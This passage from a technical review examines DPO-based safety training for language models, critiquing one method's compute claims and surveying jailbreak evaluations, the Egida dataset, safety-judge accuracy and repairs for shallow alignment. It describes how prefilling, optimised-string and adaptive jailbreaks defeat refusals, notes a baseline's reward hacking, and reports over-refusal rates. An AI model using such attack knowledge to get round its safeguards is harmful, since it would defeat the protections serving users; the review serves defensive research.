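
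IPO also stops each margin from growing without limit, but on the new data it did no better than DPO. So if the last 1.5 points are real, they probably come from fitting the target to each pair rather than from having a finite target.

The published comparison makes the stored data look better than it was. Its starting row, "Llama-7B", averages 34.8%, but combines the base model's rates on Anthropic's prompts with the fine-tuned model's rates on the other two benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's own average is 28.0%. If training started from that model, as is usual, KTO, IPO and SimPO all made it slightly less safe, although the published row suggests they made it safer.

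Some of the method's advantage may also come from comparing it with a DPO baseline that had trained too long. After 1,000 training steps, the baseline's implicit reward rose sharply while its loss collapsed and became volatile, which Deng and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. They do not report results for a DPO model from before this point, though a developer watching those curves would probably have stopped training earlier or lowered the learning rate.

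### Over-refusal and general ability

On XSTest, the re-ranked method made the model refuse more of the unsafe prompts. Best-of-n sampling mostly increased partial refusals, whether it used the hybrid reward or the text reward model. Deng and colleagues present these results in a bar chart and do not state in their discussion how often the models refused safe prompts, so the extent of over-refusal is unclear.

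Some of the published responses show why an unsafe-response rate needs a check of this kind. When asked how to get a fake ID, the re-ranked Llama-2-7B replied that there is no such thing as a fake identification card. In another response, apparently to a request for a man's credit card numbers, it replied that he had no cards on file and invited the user to apply for one. Both judges labelled both responses safe. The responses are harmless, but the first is false, the second is an invented advertisement, and neither is the clear refusal that a developer would want.

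The re-ranked method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects, from the base model's 45.9% to 43.5%, while DPO left it unchanged. Guessing would score 25%, so the method lost about 12% of the base model's margin over guessing. On the full test of about 14,000 questions, a difference of 2.4 points would rarely arise by chance.

Deng and colleagues consider the decline slight, and acceptable because safety and general ability conflict. That conflict cannot fully explain the decline, as DPO also made the model safer without lowering its MMLU score. The soft labels should have reduced the decline, because they limit how far the policy moves. The decline might instead come from training on responses sampled from a base model, since some of the safe ones were poor. Training with DPO on the same responses and measuring MMLU would test this.

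Two general-purpose reward models also scored answers to everyday instructions. One scored the re-ranked model above the base model (−2.75 against −2.91) and the other scored it below (−4.41 against −4.31), so the quality of its answers to ordinary requests probably changed little. Both scored it above the DPO model.

### What each method has to pay for

Preference training requires human labels, sampled responses, scores and weight updates. The table compares three of the conditions, with computation measured in forward passes. One forward pass means running the model once over a text of the maximum length, here 512 tokens. Deng and colleagues estimate that a backward pass, which computes the weight updates, takes twice as much computation.

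| Cost | DPO on stored pairs | Re-ranked method | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Sampling, per prompt | none | N responses, once | 8 responses in every epoch |
| Scoring, per prompt | none | almost nothing | 8 passes of a 7B model in every epoch |
| Weight updates, per pair and epoch | 6 passes | 6 passes, plus a very small reward model | 6 passes, plus training a 7B reward model |

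The re-ranked method does not reduce the need for human labels, because its hybrid reward model, like the text reward model for online DPO, was trained on the human labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Weight updates also take the same amount of compute in both methods. Each method processes two responses, with one forward pass per response and a backward pass that takes as much compute as two forward passes.

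Reading hidden states saves computation during scoring, as Feng and colleagues also found. But by Deng and colleagues' accounting, scoring is a small part of the total computation, and almost all of their 300-fold saving comes from sampling.

### Rebuilding the 300-fold saving

Deng and colleagues express each method's computation as a multiple of that used by supervised fine-tuning, which takes 3 forward passes per example. DPO takes 2.0 times as much computation, the re-ranked method 2.1 times and online DPO 688.3 times. Online DPO therefore takes about 328 times as much computation as the re-ranked method. Deng and colleagues put this ratio at about 300, including in the abstract of the version published at ACL in July 2025.

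The combined method uses 688.3 times the compute of fine-tuning, or about 2,065 forward passes per prompt and epoch. In the paper's appendix, sampling one response counts as 256 passes, so sampling eight takes 2,048, or 99% of the total. The other 17 passes would cover scoring the eight responses (8), updating the policy on one pair (6) and training the reward model on one example (3), although the appendix doesn't break them down this way.

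The re-ranked method also samples N responses per prompt before training starts. In their appendix, Deng and colleagues count this step as one extra forward pass in total. This explains the 2.1 figure, since one pass spread over three epochs adds 0.11 to DPO's 2.0. If they had counted the step as they count online DPO, eight responses would have added 2,048 passes. They do not specify N for this step, but they use eight for online DPO and in their tests of the hybrid reward.

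The next table repeats the calculation with that sampling included. All costs are in forward passes per prompt.

| Epochs | Online DPO | Re-ranked, sampling charged as one pass | Re-ranked, sampling charged in full | Saving with sampling charged in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,065 | 7 | 2,054 | none |
| 3 | 6,195 | 19 | 2,066 | 3.0-fold |
| 5 | 10,325 | 31 | 2,078 | 5.0-fold |

For one epoch, online DPO and the re-ranked method use the same compute to within 1%, because both sample eight responses to each prompt. Online DPO samples again in every later epoch and the re-ranked method doesn't, so the re-ranked method reduces compute by a factor roughly equal to the number of epochs.

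The charge of 256 passes per response is itself far too high for normal practice. The appendix assumes a prompt of 128 tokens and a total length of 512, so the model writes 384 tokens. It charges every new token for a fresh pass over all the text so far, which is about 320 tokens on average. 384 × 320 / 512 comes to 240 full-length passes. (The formula as printed, with slightly different numbers, gives 241, which the paper reports as 256.)

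Ordinary generation software avoids this repetition by storing the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. The model then processes each token once, so a whole response takes about as many operations as one forward pass. One pass is therefore a reasonable estimate for one response, but the appendix counts one pass for all the re-ranked method's samples together and 256 passes for each online DPO response.

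With a cache for both methods, online DPO takes about 25 passes per prompt in each epoch, 8 for sampling and the same 17 as before. The re-ranked method takes 8 once, plus 6 in each epoch. Online DPO therefore needs 1.8 times as many passes over one epoch, 2.9 times as many over three and 3.3 times as many over five. The ratio cannot exceed about 4.2. Part of the saving comes from the re-ranked method's scoring, which takes little compute. The inflated sampling count had hidden this.

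Sampling takes longer than the operation count suggests because a model has to generate its tokens one after another. If sampling took nearly all the time, the saving in hours would again be close to the number of epochs. Under any of these assumptions, the saving for one to five epochs is at most about five-fold. It could be larger for a developer who already had a suitable set of responses from the policy, or who reused one set for many training runs. A 300-fold saving would require one method to get its responses without any computation while the other generated its own without a cache.

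The correction also affects the comparison with ordinary DPO. By the published figures, the re-ranked method uses only 5% more compute than DPO. With cached sampling included, it uses about 2.3 times as much for one epoch (14 passes against 6) and 1.4 times as much for three. Fine-tuning uses less compute than either method, and for Llama-2-13B it produced nearly the same average safety.

### Untested conditions

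All the harmful prompts were plain requests or attempts that crowdworkers had improvised. Deng and colleagues used the base questions from Salad-Bench, not the versions modified with attack methods, and ran no optimised jailbreaks. Anthropic's red-team data consists of conversations with several turns, but the published examples are single requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained models remain safe when a user persists.

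They also report no repeated training runs. Do-Not-Answer has 939 prompts, so a rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point from the choice of prompts alone, and a different random seed in training could add more variation. The gains for Llama-2-7B and Qwen are large enough that they would probably appear again if training were repeated, but the ranking of fine-tuning, DPO and re-ranking for Llama-2-13B might change.

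The models are small and old, and none had previous safety training. Sampling from a current chat model would produce far fewer pairs of a safe and an unsafe response to train on.

Some details would need to be settled before the experiment could be reproduced. The appendix of the revised paper gives the scaling factor α as 1, but the earlier worked example used 7.5. With α at 1, a reward gap of 0.2 produces a label confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.82, which is so soft that training on such a pair would hardly change the policy.

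### Later work

No independent replication appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest later study, *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), also built a small reward model on hidden states and used it for safety training with DPO. It ran a sparse autoencoder on the last token's hidden state from a single layer, then kept the 128 features that were active more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones and the 128 with the opposite pattern. A small network converts the hidden state's projections onto these features' 256 directions into a score.

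Their training ran for up to five rounds. In each round, the policy generated two responses to every question, one meant to be good and one meant to be bad, and they discarded the pair if the reward model scored the bad one higher. They then ran DPO for three epochs on the remaining pairs. Filtering gave better results than keeping every pair. With Gemma-2-2B, the sparse reward model also led to higher accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF than any text reward model in the comparison. That reward model was trained on only 1,000 labelled examples, so a developer might need far fewer human labels than Deng and colleagues used.

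This supports the representation-based reward but not the re-ranking, because the policy wrote new responses in every round. The safety measure is also weak. Liu, Li and colleagues counted how often the trained model assigned a higher probability to the safer of two stored responses, and did not have a judge label what the model wrote. The Manacá experiments showed that a model can learn to favour refusals in stored pairs and still comply with every request.

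Developers who use DPO for safety in 2026 have not clearly moved towards hidden-state rewards. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes adding one safety dataset specifically for DPO, but relying on a judge model that reads responses as text. Menezes and colleagues had based their unsuccessful self-generated pairs on llm-jp-dpo, an earlier recipe of the same kind. A recipe that works on one model can evidently fail on another, and Deng and colleagues' method has so far been tested on only three models.

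## Tests on jailbreak prompts left out of training

Deng and colleagues ran no jailbreaks, so their results are weak evidence about what happens when a user tries to defeat the training. Other researchers have attacked DPO-trained models, but their attacks range from replaying a saved list of prompts to studying the defence and designing an attack around it. Two models with the same attack success rate (ASR) can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to break.

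### Six levels of attack

The levels run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest.

1. Plain harmful requests, with no attack added, are what most of the DPO studies used, including *More is Less*, the refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* and the Manacá tests. Deng and colleagues' questions from Do-Not-Answer and Salad-Bench also belong here. The translated requests that Neuwinger and colleagues used are slightly harder.
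2. Human red-team dialogues are attacks that people improvised against an earlier model and that researchers replay against a new one. Deng and colleagues' prompts from Anthropic are of this kind. Ganguli and colleagues ran a harder test, because their crowdworkers attacked each system live and could change tactics after every reply.
3. Templates seen in training are fixed wrappers, such as a role-play, into which an attacker can insert any request. The test puts new requests into a familiar wrapper. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) studied prompts that contain a batch of twelve questions. Attacks in this format succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the type of harmless question in the batch. DPO with ready-made answers from public datasets reduced the rate to zero.
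4. Unseen templates are wrappers that the developers left out of training. Success rates vary widely between them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, found that an unmodified Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 51% of the harmful prompts in one jailbreak collection and 93% in another.
5. Optimised attacks come from a program that keeps changing a prompt until the model complies. Some programs use the model's internals to find a string of characters that makes refusal unlikely. Others have a second language model rewrite the prompt after reading each reply, which requires no access to the internals.
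6. Adaptive attackers know how the defence works and choose or redesign their method to defeat it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a prompt from a fixed set never adjusts to the defence's response, whereas an attacker who reads the response can learn where the defence is weak. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, they exceeded 90% ASR against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

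The order of attacks by strength is only approximate, because a strong type of attack can be weak if the attacker runs it with little computation. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested plain requests, an automated attacker that rewrites its prompts, and optimised strings of characters. The researchers used a transfer attack for the strings, which reuses strings found on a different model, and ran the search for 50 steps on 25 samples. Nasr and colleagues give 500 steps as the usual length.

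The experiments with RSO, RS-DPO, WPO and SparseRM can't be placed on this scale because none of them tested whether the trained model's responses were safe.

### How the Egida study built its data

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center tested DPO on jailbreak templates left out of training. They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, including AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, and sorted them by hand into 27 topics. They then applied 20 attack styles to each request, 18 from published work and two in which a language model rewrote the request. Together with the original requests, this gave 61,830 prompts, which they named Egida. The team removed cases in which the rewriting model refused, which presumably explains why the total is 99 short of 2,949 × 21.

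The training and test sets share no topics or attack styles. The training set covers eleven styles and six broad topics, such as cybercrime and hate. The test set covers the other nine styles and the topics of illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. A request for a fake identity card would probably be a test prompt, because fraud counts as non-violent crime.

Some attacks and topics in the test set resemble ones in the training set. One published family of attacks has two variants in the training set and a third in the test set, and bioterrorism is a training topic while bioweapons is a test topic. But the test is harder than a random split would be, because the team deliberately put the two styles that drew the most unsafe answers from the original models into the test set, and kept all seven variants of another family out of training.

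The targets were the official chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion), all of which had already gone through preference training. For each target, the team built the pairs as follows:

1. Run the training prompts through the target model and keep the unsafe answers as the rejected responses.
2. Have two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, answer the plain version of each request under an instruction to be as harmless as possible.
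3. Check these answers with Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's safety classifier, and review them by hand.
4. Use the safe answer as the chosen response for every version of that request, preferring Mistral's because Phi's were mostly one-line refusals.

The chosen response therefore does not depend on the attack. DPO trains the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the same request without the disguise.

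The attacks also draw more unsafe answers from models that are already fairly safe, which otherwise give too few. If an attack succeeds 35% of the time, about three responses are enough to get one unsafe answer, which is paired with a safe answer from another source. The team obtained between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model this way.

### Results on unseen attacks

The attack success rate (ASR) on the Egida test set fell by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of the four models. Exact rates for the other three come from the model cards that the team published as HPAI-BSC, including *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*. The team applied the same test templates to ALERT-Base, a separate set of harmful requests. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and its hard subset has about 1,000 of the most difficult. All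 figures are percentages before and after DPO.

| Model | ASR, Egida test | ASR, ALERT-Base | Refusals, OR-Bench | Refusals, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 → 3.8 | 44.6 → 3.8 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 32.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.1 → 32.2 | 54.4 → 41.0 | 2.1 → 2.9 | 17.5 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.5 → 12.5 | 32.9 → 21.0 | 1.5 → 1.6 | 10.2 → 17.0 |

Model family mattered more than size. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was easier to attack than Qwen2.5-72B, but after training on only 1,000 pairs it was safer. Three of the models made most of their improvement within the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen2.5-7B kept improving steadily as the data grew. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the two families' technical reports to explain the difference. Both families were pretrained on datasets of similar size and went through DPO before release.

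After training, attack success varied much more by attack style than by topic. The most effective styles were different for each model, even within a family, so a developer can't find one model's weak points by testing a related one. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of around 5% for the most successful style, but this can't be true of all four models. Qwen2.5-7B's 32.2% success rate is an average over styles, so its most successful style must succeed at least that often.

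The team also varied the number of attack styles (1, 2, 4, 8 or 12) and topics (1, 2, 4 or 6) in the training data. More variety lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs had a stronger effect. This is encouraging for developers, who cannot anticipate every kind of attack. But all the test styles were fixed templates, so the result extends only to the fourth level of the scale.

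### Over-refusal

Llama-3.1-8B became much safer without refusing more harmless prompts, so it must have learned something more specific than refusing whatever looks suspicious. Both Qwen models refused 6.5 to 7 points more of the hard harmless prompts and had a much smaller gain in safety. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate spiked after about 2,000 pairs and passed 20% on both sets at close to 4,000. Its multiple-choice scores held steady, but its answers to open-ended knowledge questions overlapped much less with the correct answers, probably in large part because of refusals.

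To test the effect of more data, the team added unlabelled prompts from other datasets and applied the training templates to them. With 50,000 training examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The model family that quickly learns to refuse attacks also learns to refuse harmless requests just as readily, so a developer needs to monitor both refusal rates and stop training early.

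These refusal rates come from a keyword search, which can miss refusals, as it probably did in *More is Less*. The search can also count a helpful answer as a refusal, because the answer could contain listed keywords such as "unethical" or "harm reduction".

A common way to limit over-refusal is to mix harmless examples into the training data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against it because every mixture they tried gave a higher ASR than safety pairs alone. However, they compared the mixtures only on ASR, so the comparison doesn't show whether the harmless examples reduced over-refusal. *Safety in Batches?* included harmless questions and still reached an ASR of zero, though against a single attack format that the model had seen in training.

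### What the training cost

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate that the longest training runs would cost about $3 for the small models (1.59 hours on one H100 GPU) and $20 for the large ones (10.23 hours), at just under $2 an hour. The model card for Qwen2.5-72B lists 10.23 hours and 64 GPUs. If the run used all 64 GPUs for that long, it would take about 655 GPU-hours and cost nearly $1,300. The lower cost seems more likely, because the paper reports that all 270 training runs took 44.8 hours in total, or about ten minutes each.

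The estimate appears to cover only the DPO run. A developer starting from scratch would also have to run the target model on thousands of attack prompts, generate the safe answers, classify both and review some by hand. The team spent 1,029 hours of computation on safety evaluation, 23 times as much as on all the training runs together. Someone who reuses the released safe answers and tests only one model could still do all of this cheaply.

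### Why the mixed-source pairs worked

Egida's preference pairs resemble the ones that did worst in *More is Less*. The rejected answer always comes from the model being trained and the chosen answer always comes from another model, so the trained model could lower the loss just by writing more like Mistral. All four models still became safer, on a harder test than the plain requests in *More is Less*.

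One possible reason is that Egida's targets already refused most attacks. If all the test prompts are treated alike, the odds of an unsafe answer fell by a factor of about 13 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2 for the two Qwen models. A factor of 13 greatly reduces unsafe answers from a model that already refuses two attacks in three, but not from one that almost never refuses. Menezes and colleagues similarly attribute Manacá's failures to a strong tendency to comply, combined with a small dataset. The dataset's size is the less convincing explanation, because one of their sets had over four times as many pairs as Egida's largest.

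Starting from a safety-tuned model is not enough by itself, since *Unintentional Unalignment* and *More is Less* also started from safety-tuned models. Every Egida target was already safety-tuned, so the study cannot show how much this contributed.

The attack templates are another difference. The experiments on variety suggest that training on one attack style works nearly as well as training on twelve, but every run included at least one, so they cannot show whether training needs attacks at all. Missing templates are unlikely to explain the failures in *More is Less*, where the test prompts were not disguised. In Egida, the templates may have helped mainly by getting unsafe answers from models that would have refused the plain requests.

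The team used a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁷ for the small models and 10⁻⁶ for the large ones. This may have kept the policy from copying Mistral's style before it learned to refuse, but the team reports no comparison of different rates on the same model. The learning rate does not explain the gap between model families, because the team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same rate, batch size and recipe.

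The judges also differed. *More is Less* counted only the answers GPT-4o rated most harmful, while the Egida study used Llama Guard 3 to score the tests. Llama Guard 3 had also approved the chosen answers in the Egida training data, so training pushed the models towards answers it accepts. If Llama Guard 3 overlooks some type of harmful answer, the error could affect both the training and the test. The team's manual review reduces that risk, and running a second judge on the saved test answers would measure it.

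The most likely explanation is probably that Egida's chosen answers had all been labelled safe and its rejected answers unsafe, while the worst sets in *More is Less* had no such check. Xu and colleagues' gain from dropping pairs whose two answers had the same safety label also fits this explanation. A direct test would be to rebuild one of those sets from *More is Less*, keep only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and train the same models again.

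### How far to trust the judge

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with human raters on 1,000 responses from ten models. Three of five team members labelled each response safe, unsafe or uncertain. With uncertain labels excluded, Llama Guard 3 agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time. The paper reports 75.48% agreement among the raters and concludes that Llama Guard 3 agrees with people more than they agree with one another.

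That comparison seems to mix two measures. All three raters agreed on 726 responses, and exactly two agreed on another 247. Each response has three pairs of raters, so the share of pairs that agreed is

(3 × 726 + 247) / 3,000 = 80.8%

Two raters therefore agreed with each other about 81% of the time, even with "uncertain" counted as a separate answer. The 75.48% is probably the share of responses on which all three agreed, a stricter standard. The judge agreed with a rater 78% of the time, nearly as often as another rater would. But 63% of the raters' definite labels were "safe", so a judge that called everything safe would have reached 63% agreement.

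Results under attack may be worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels of responses to attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

The judges may still be useful despite their near-chance accuracy, because the test left out nearly all the easy refusals. To save effort, the researchers had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. A judge that always agreed with the first one would flag everything in this set and score exactly 50%. The near-chance accuracy shows that judges tend to wrongly flag the same responses as the first judge. The Barcelona sample included easy cases, so the two studies are compatible.

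False alarms appear to have been common. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% were harmful, although the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round. The problem grows with the number of attempts, as it does when best-of-n selects responses with a faulty reward model. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times will get at least one false success 63% of the time, and some attacks in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

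A deliberately pessimistic calculation shows which of Egida's improvements would remain despite errors of this kind. If 40% of the judge's flags before training were false alarms, and after training it raised no false alarms but missed half of the unsafe answers, Llama-3.1-8B's ASR would have fallen from about 21% to 8%, still a clear improvement, but Qwen2.5-72B's would have risen from 14% to 25%. The judge's errors are unlikely to have shifted this far in Egida's favour. However, none of the 1,000 human-labelled responses came from a model after Egida training, so the judge's accuracy on those models is unknown.

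### Other DPO studies with new attacks

In Wang, Zhu and colleagues' method, a Qwen3 model writes its own safety guideline. It receives a few harmful and harmless prompts, drafts rules for telling them apart, and revises the rules based on its mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to follow the rules without them in the prompt. For DPO, the researchers sample several responses from the fine-tuned model and pair a correct one with an incorrect one.

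The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were trained only on data derived from one jailbreak collection. Wang, Zhu and colleagues then tested them on three other sets of harmful prompts and with two automated attacks aimed at each model. The success rates of the automated attacks fell by 24 to 26 percentage points after training. Attacks aimed at each model give better evidence than a fixed set of templates, though a determined attacker could use other methods.

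DPO probably contributed little to these results. On new prompts from the training collection, supervised fine-tuning alone raised the average of the safety rate and the rate of answering harmless prompts by 14.1 points for the smaller model and 13.3 for the larger. DPO used only 240 pairs and mainly shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal.

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, report a larger drop in attack success rate, from 59.7% to 3.0% after DPO on Llama-3-8B. However, they counted an attack as successful only if it also got past separate filters on the model's input and output, so the 3.0% is the rate for the whole system. In a smaller test with 60 prompts, half of them harmful, the rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from nine successes to three if the rates refer to the 30 harmful prompts.

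*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) takes the most demanding approach, which is to train the attacker as well. An attacker model rewrites each request in two ways, and the defender samples two responses to each version. A judge picks the better response and the more effective rewrite, and both models update with a DPO loss. The attacker's prompts therefore keep changing as the defender improves.

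The attacker also rewrites harmless requests, and wins if the defender withholds a direct answer, so training penalises over-refusal. A simpler game, in which the attacker wins whenever the defender's response is bad, would reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. A further check disqualifies rewrites that change the meaning of the original request.

Paulus and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and report that their defender withstood strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. They also found training more stable when the responses came from a running average of the model's recent weights rather than its latest version. Their game covers only natural-language attacks, and they leave garbled strings of characters to a separate filter that detects improbable text.

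## Why DPO-trained refusals fail under stronger attacks, and proposed repairs

DPO's protection against attacks is uneven. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, found that DPO cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 54.7% to 21.0% but left another's unchanged at 52.1%. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO made Mistral-7B safer on plain requests but easier to break with optimised strings of characters.

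Researchers have attributed the failure of DPO-trained refusals under stronger attacks to four factors: where in a response training acts, how strongly the loss pushes towards refusing, how evenly the model learns the two responses in a preference pair, and which parts of the network refusals depend on. Building better preference pairs, through better sampling and scoring of responses, could fix some of these problems but not others.

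### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Once a model has written the opening words of a refusal, the rest follows easily, so training can lower the loss mostly by changing the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues described this weakness, known as shallow safety alignment, in 2024. A model with it may refuse a request when it has not yet written anything, but continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

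A prefilling attack exploits this directly by supplying the opening of the model's answer. Many optimised attacks exploit it indirectly, by searching for text that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing to the request.

Zhao and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of trained models with those of the originals. DPO changed the probabilities mainly for the first few tokens, while fine-tuning on refusals that follow a harmful opening changed them much further into the response. When a harmful opening came first, the DPO model gave refusals an even lower probability than the original model did.

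In ordinary preference pairs, each refusal directly follows the prompt, so the model never trains on a response that begins with harmful instructions and then stops. Re-ranking can't supply such examples if none of the stored responses has this form. A developer could create them by sampling continuations of harmful openings and scoring the results.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) say in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that alignment is superficial in another sense, because models recognise the surface signs of a harmful request without working out why it is harmful. Within the first 11 layers, they switched off the attention heads that best distinguished right from wrong answers to commonsense questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on those questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but it still answered 99.6% of harmful requests safely. The harmful requests were undisguised, and a model may be able to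 refuse those without much reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether disguised requests succeed because models reason poorly.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Zhao and colleagues locate a further fault in the loss itself. Their analysis simplifies a response to a single choice from a list of options. Write ρ(y) for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed an option's probability. For a refusal y_c and a harmful response y_r, each DPO update moves the weights in the direction

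βw · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)], where w = ρ(y_r)^β / [ρ(y_c)^β + ρ(y_r)^β]

The factor w is the familiar σ(−m), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows.

A language model gives every option a score s(y), called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of log π(y|x) is therefore ∇s(y) minus an average of the gradients of all the scores. That average is the same for both responses, so it cancels and leaves

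βw · [∇s(y_c) − ∇s(y_r)]

The update raises the refusal's score and lowers the harmful response's. If the gap between them has widened by C since training began, the update's weight w equals 1/(1 + e^(βC)), which is less than e^(−βC). The update therefore shrinks once the refusal has gained enough on this one harmful response, even if the refusal is still unlikely.

Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time, gives instructions 40% of the time and gives hints 50% of the time. The only training pair has the refusal as the preferred response and the instructions as the rejected one. If the scores can move independently, the probabilities are as follows when w has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value.

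| β | Widening of the gap | Refusal | Instructions | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 30% | 16% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 30 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPO stops raising the refusal's score too soon, but how soon depends heavily on β. The problem is serious at β = 1.5, the value Deng and colleagues used, and almost absent at β = 0.1. Deng and colleagues' soft labels make the problem worse. With a reward gap of 0.2, training would stop when the score gap had widened by 1, leaving the refusal at 18%. Better sampling would help in this example, because a second pair with the hints as the rejected response would push the hints down too.

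The analysis also allows for likelihood displacement, which can make the refusal less likely still.

### Refusing after a harmful opening, and unlearning

Zhao and colleagues' repair, dual-objective optimisation, replaces the DPO loss with a sum of two terms:

−log π(y_c | x, opening of y_r) − (2/β) · log σ(−β log ρ(y_r))

The first term uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length. The second, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the harmful response below its value under the reference model, with a gradient that shrinks as that probability falls. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which has 80% of the total weight, protects the model's other abilities.

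Fine-tuning pushes the refusal's score up with a strength of 1 − π(y_c), so the push fades only as the refusal's probability approaches 1. However, the published comparison of gradients omits a factor of 2 from the second term. With that factor restored and the harmful openings removed, the first update points in the same direction as DPO's. The two losses diverge only as the harmful response becomes less likely.

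A weighted version gives more weight to tokens such as "cannot". Each refusal token's weight is the fifth root of the ratio between its probability under a DPO-trained model and its probability under the reference model. A token that is 32 times likelier under the DPO-trained model therefore gets a weight of 2.

The training set had 400 harmful prompts. The original model wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful responses. The pairs were therefore nearly self-generated, although the team checked them by hand rather than selecting them with a reward model. The table shows percentages for ASR and for accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test.

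| Model and training | Prefilled | Optimised string | Optimised readable prompt | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning with harmful openings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| Dual-objective | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| Dual-objective, weighted | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 |
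| Gemma-2-2B, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning with harmful openings | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 |
| Dual-objective | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 |
| Dual-objective, weighted | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 50.7 |

Against prefilled attacks, fine-tuning with harmful openings accounts for nearly all of the improvement over DPO. The unlearning term helps more against optimised strings, where it lowers ASR by about five points on both models. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmful openings to DPO, it resisted prefilled attacks better, but the gain was smaller than for fine-tuning. Both the data and the loss therefore seem to matter.

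The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because it trained for ten epochs on only 400 pairs. Most of the robustness came in the first epoch, and further training reduced DPO's general ability more than that of the other methods.

The attacks were also weaker than their names suggest. The team optimised the strings and readable prompts against the original models and reused them on every trained version, so none were adapted to the repair. In the multi-turn test, the trained model wrote only the last reply, after the original model had written the earlier ones. With about 100 conversations per model, each rate has a standard error of five percentage points, so most of the multi-turn differences could be due to chance.

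The over-refusal rates Zhao and colleagues report, around 40% even for the original models, are probably wrong. They describe the test as 350 safe prompts from XSTest, but only 250 of XSTest's 450 prompts are safe. A model that refused only the 200 unsafe prompts would refuse 44% of the full set, so the reported rates probably include many correct refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested Gemma-2-2B on 100 safe prompts and measured 2% over-refusal for the original model and 9% after weighted dual-objective training.

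### Uneven learning of the two responses

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* proposes that a model may understand one response in a pair much better than the other and overfit to it. The researchers measure understanding by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about each token of the response. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the safe response to a harmful request usually scored higher than the unsafe one.

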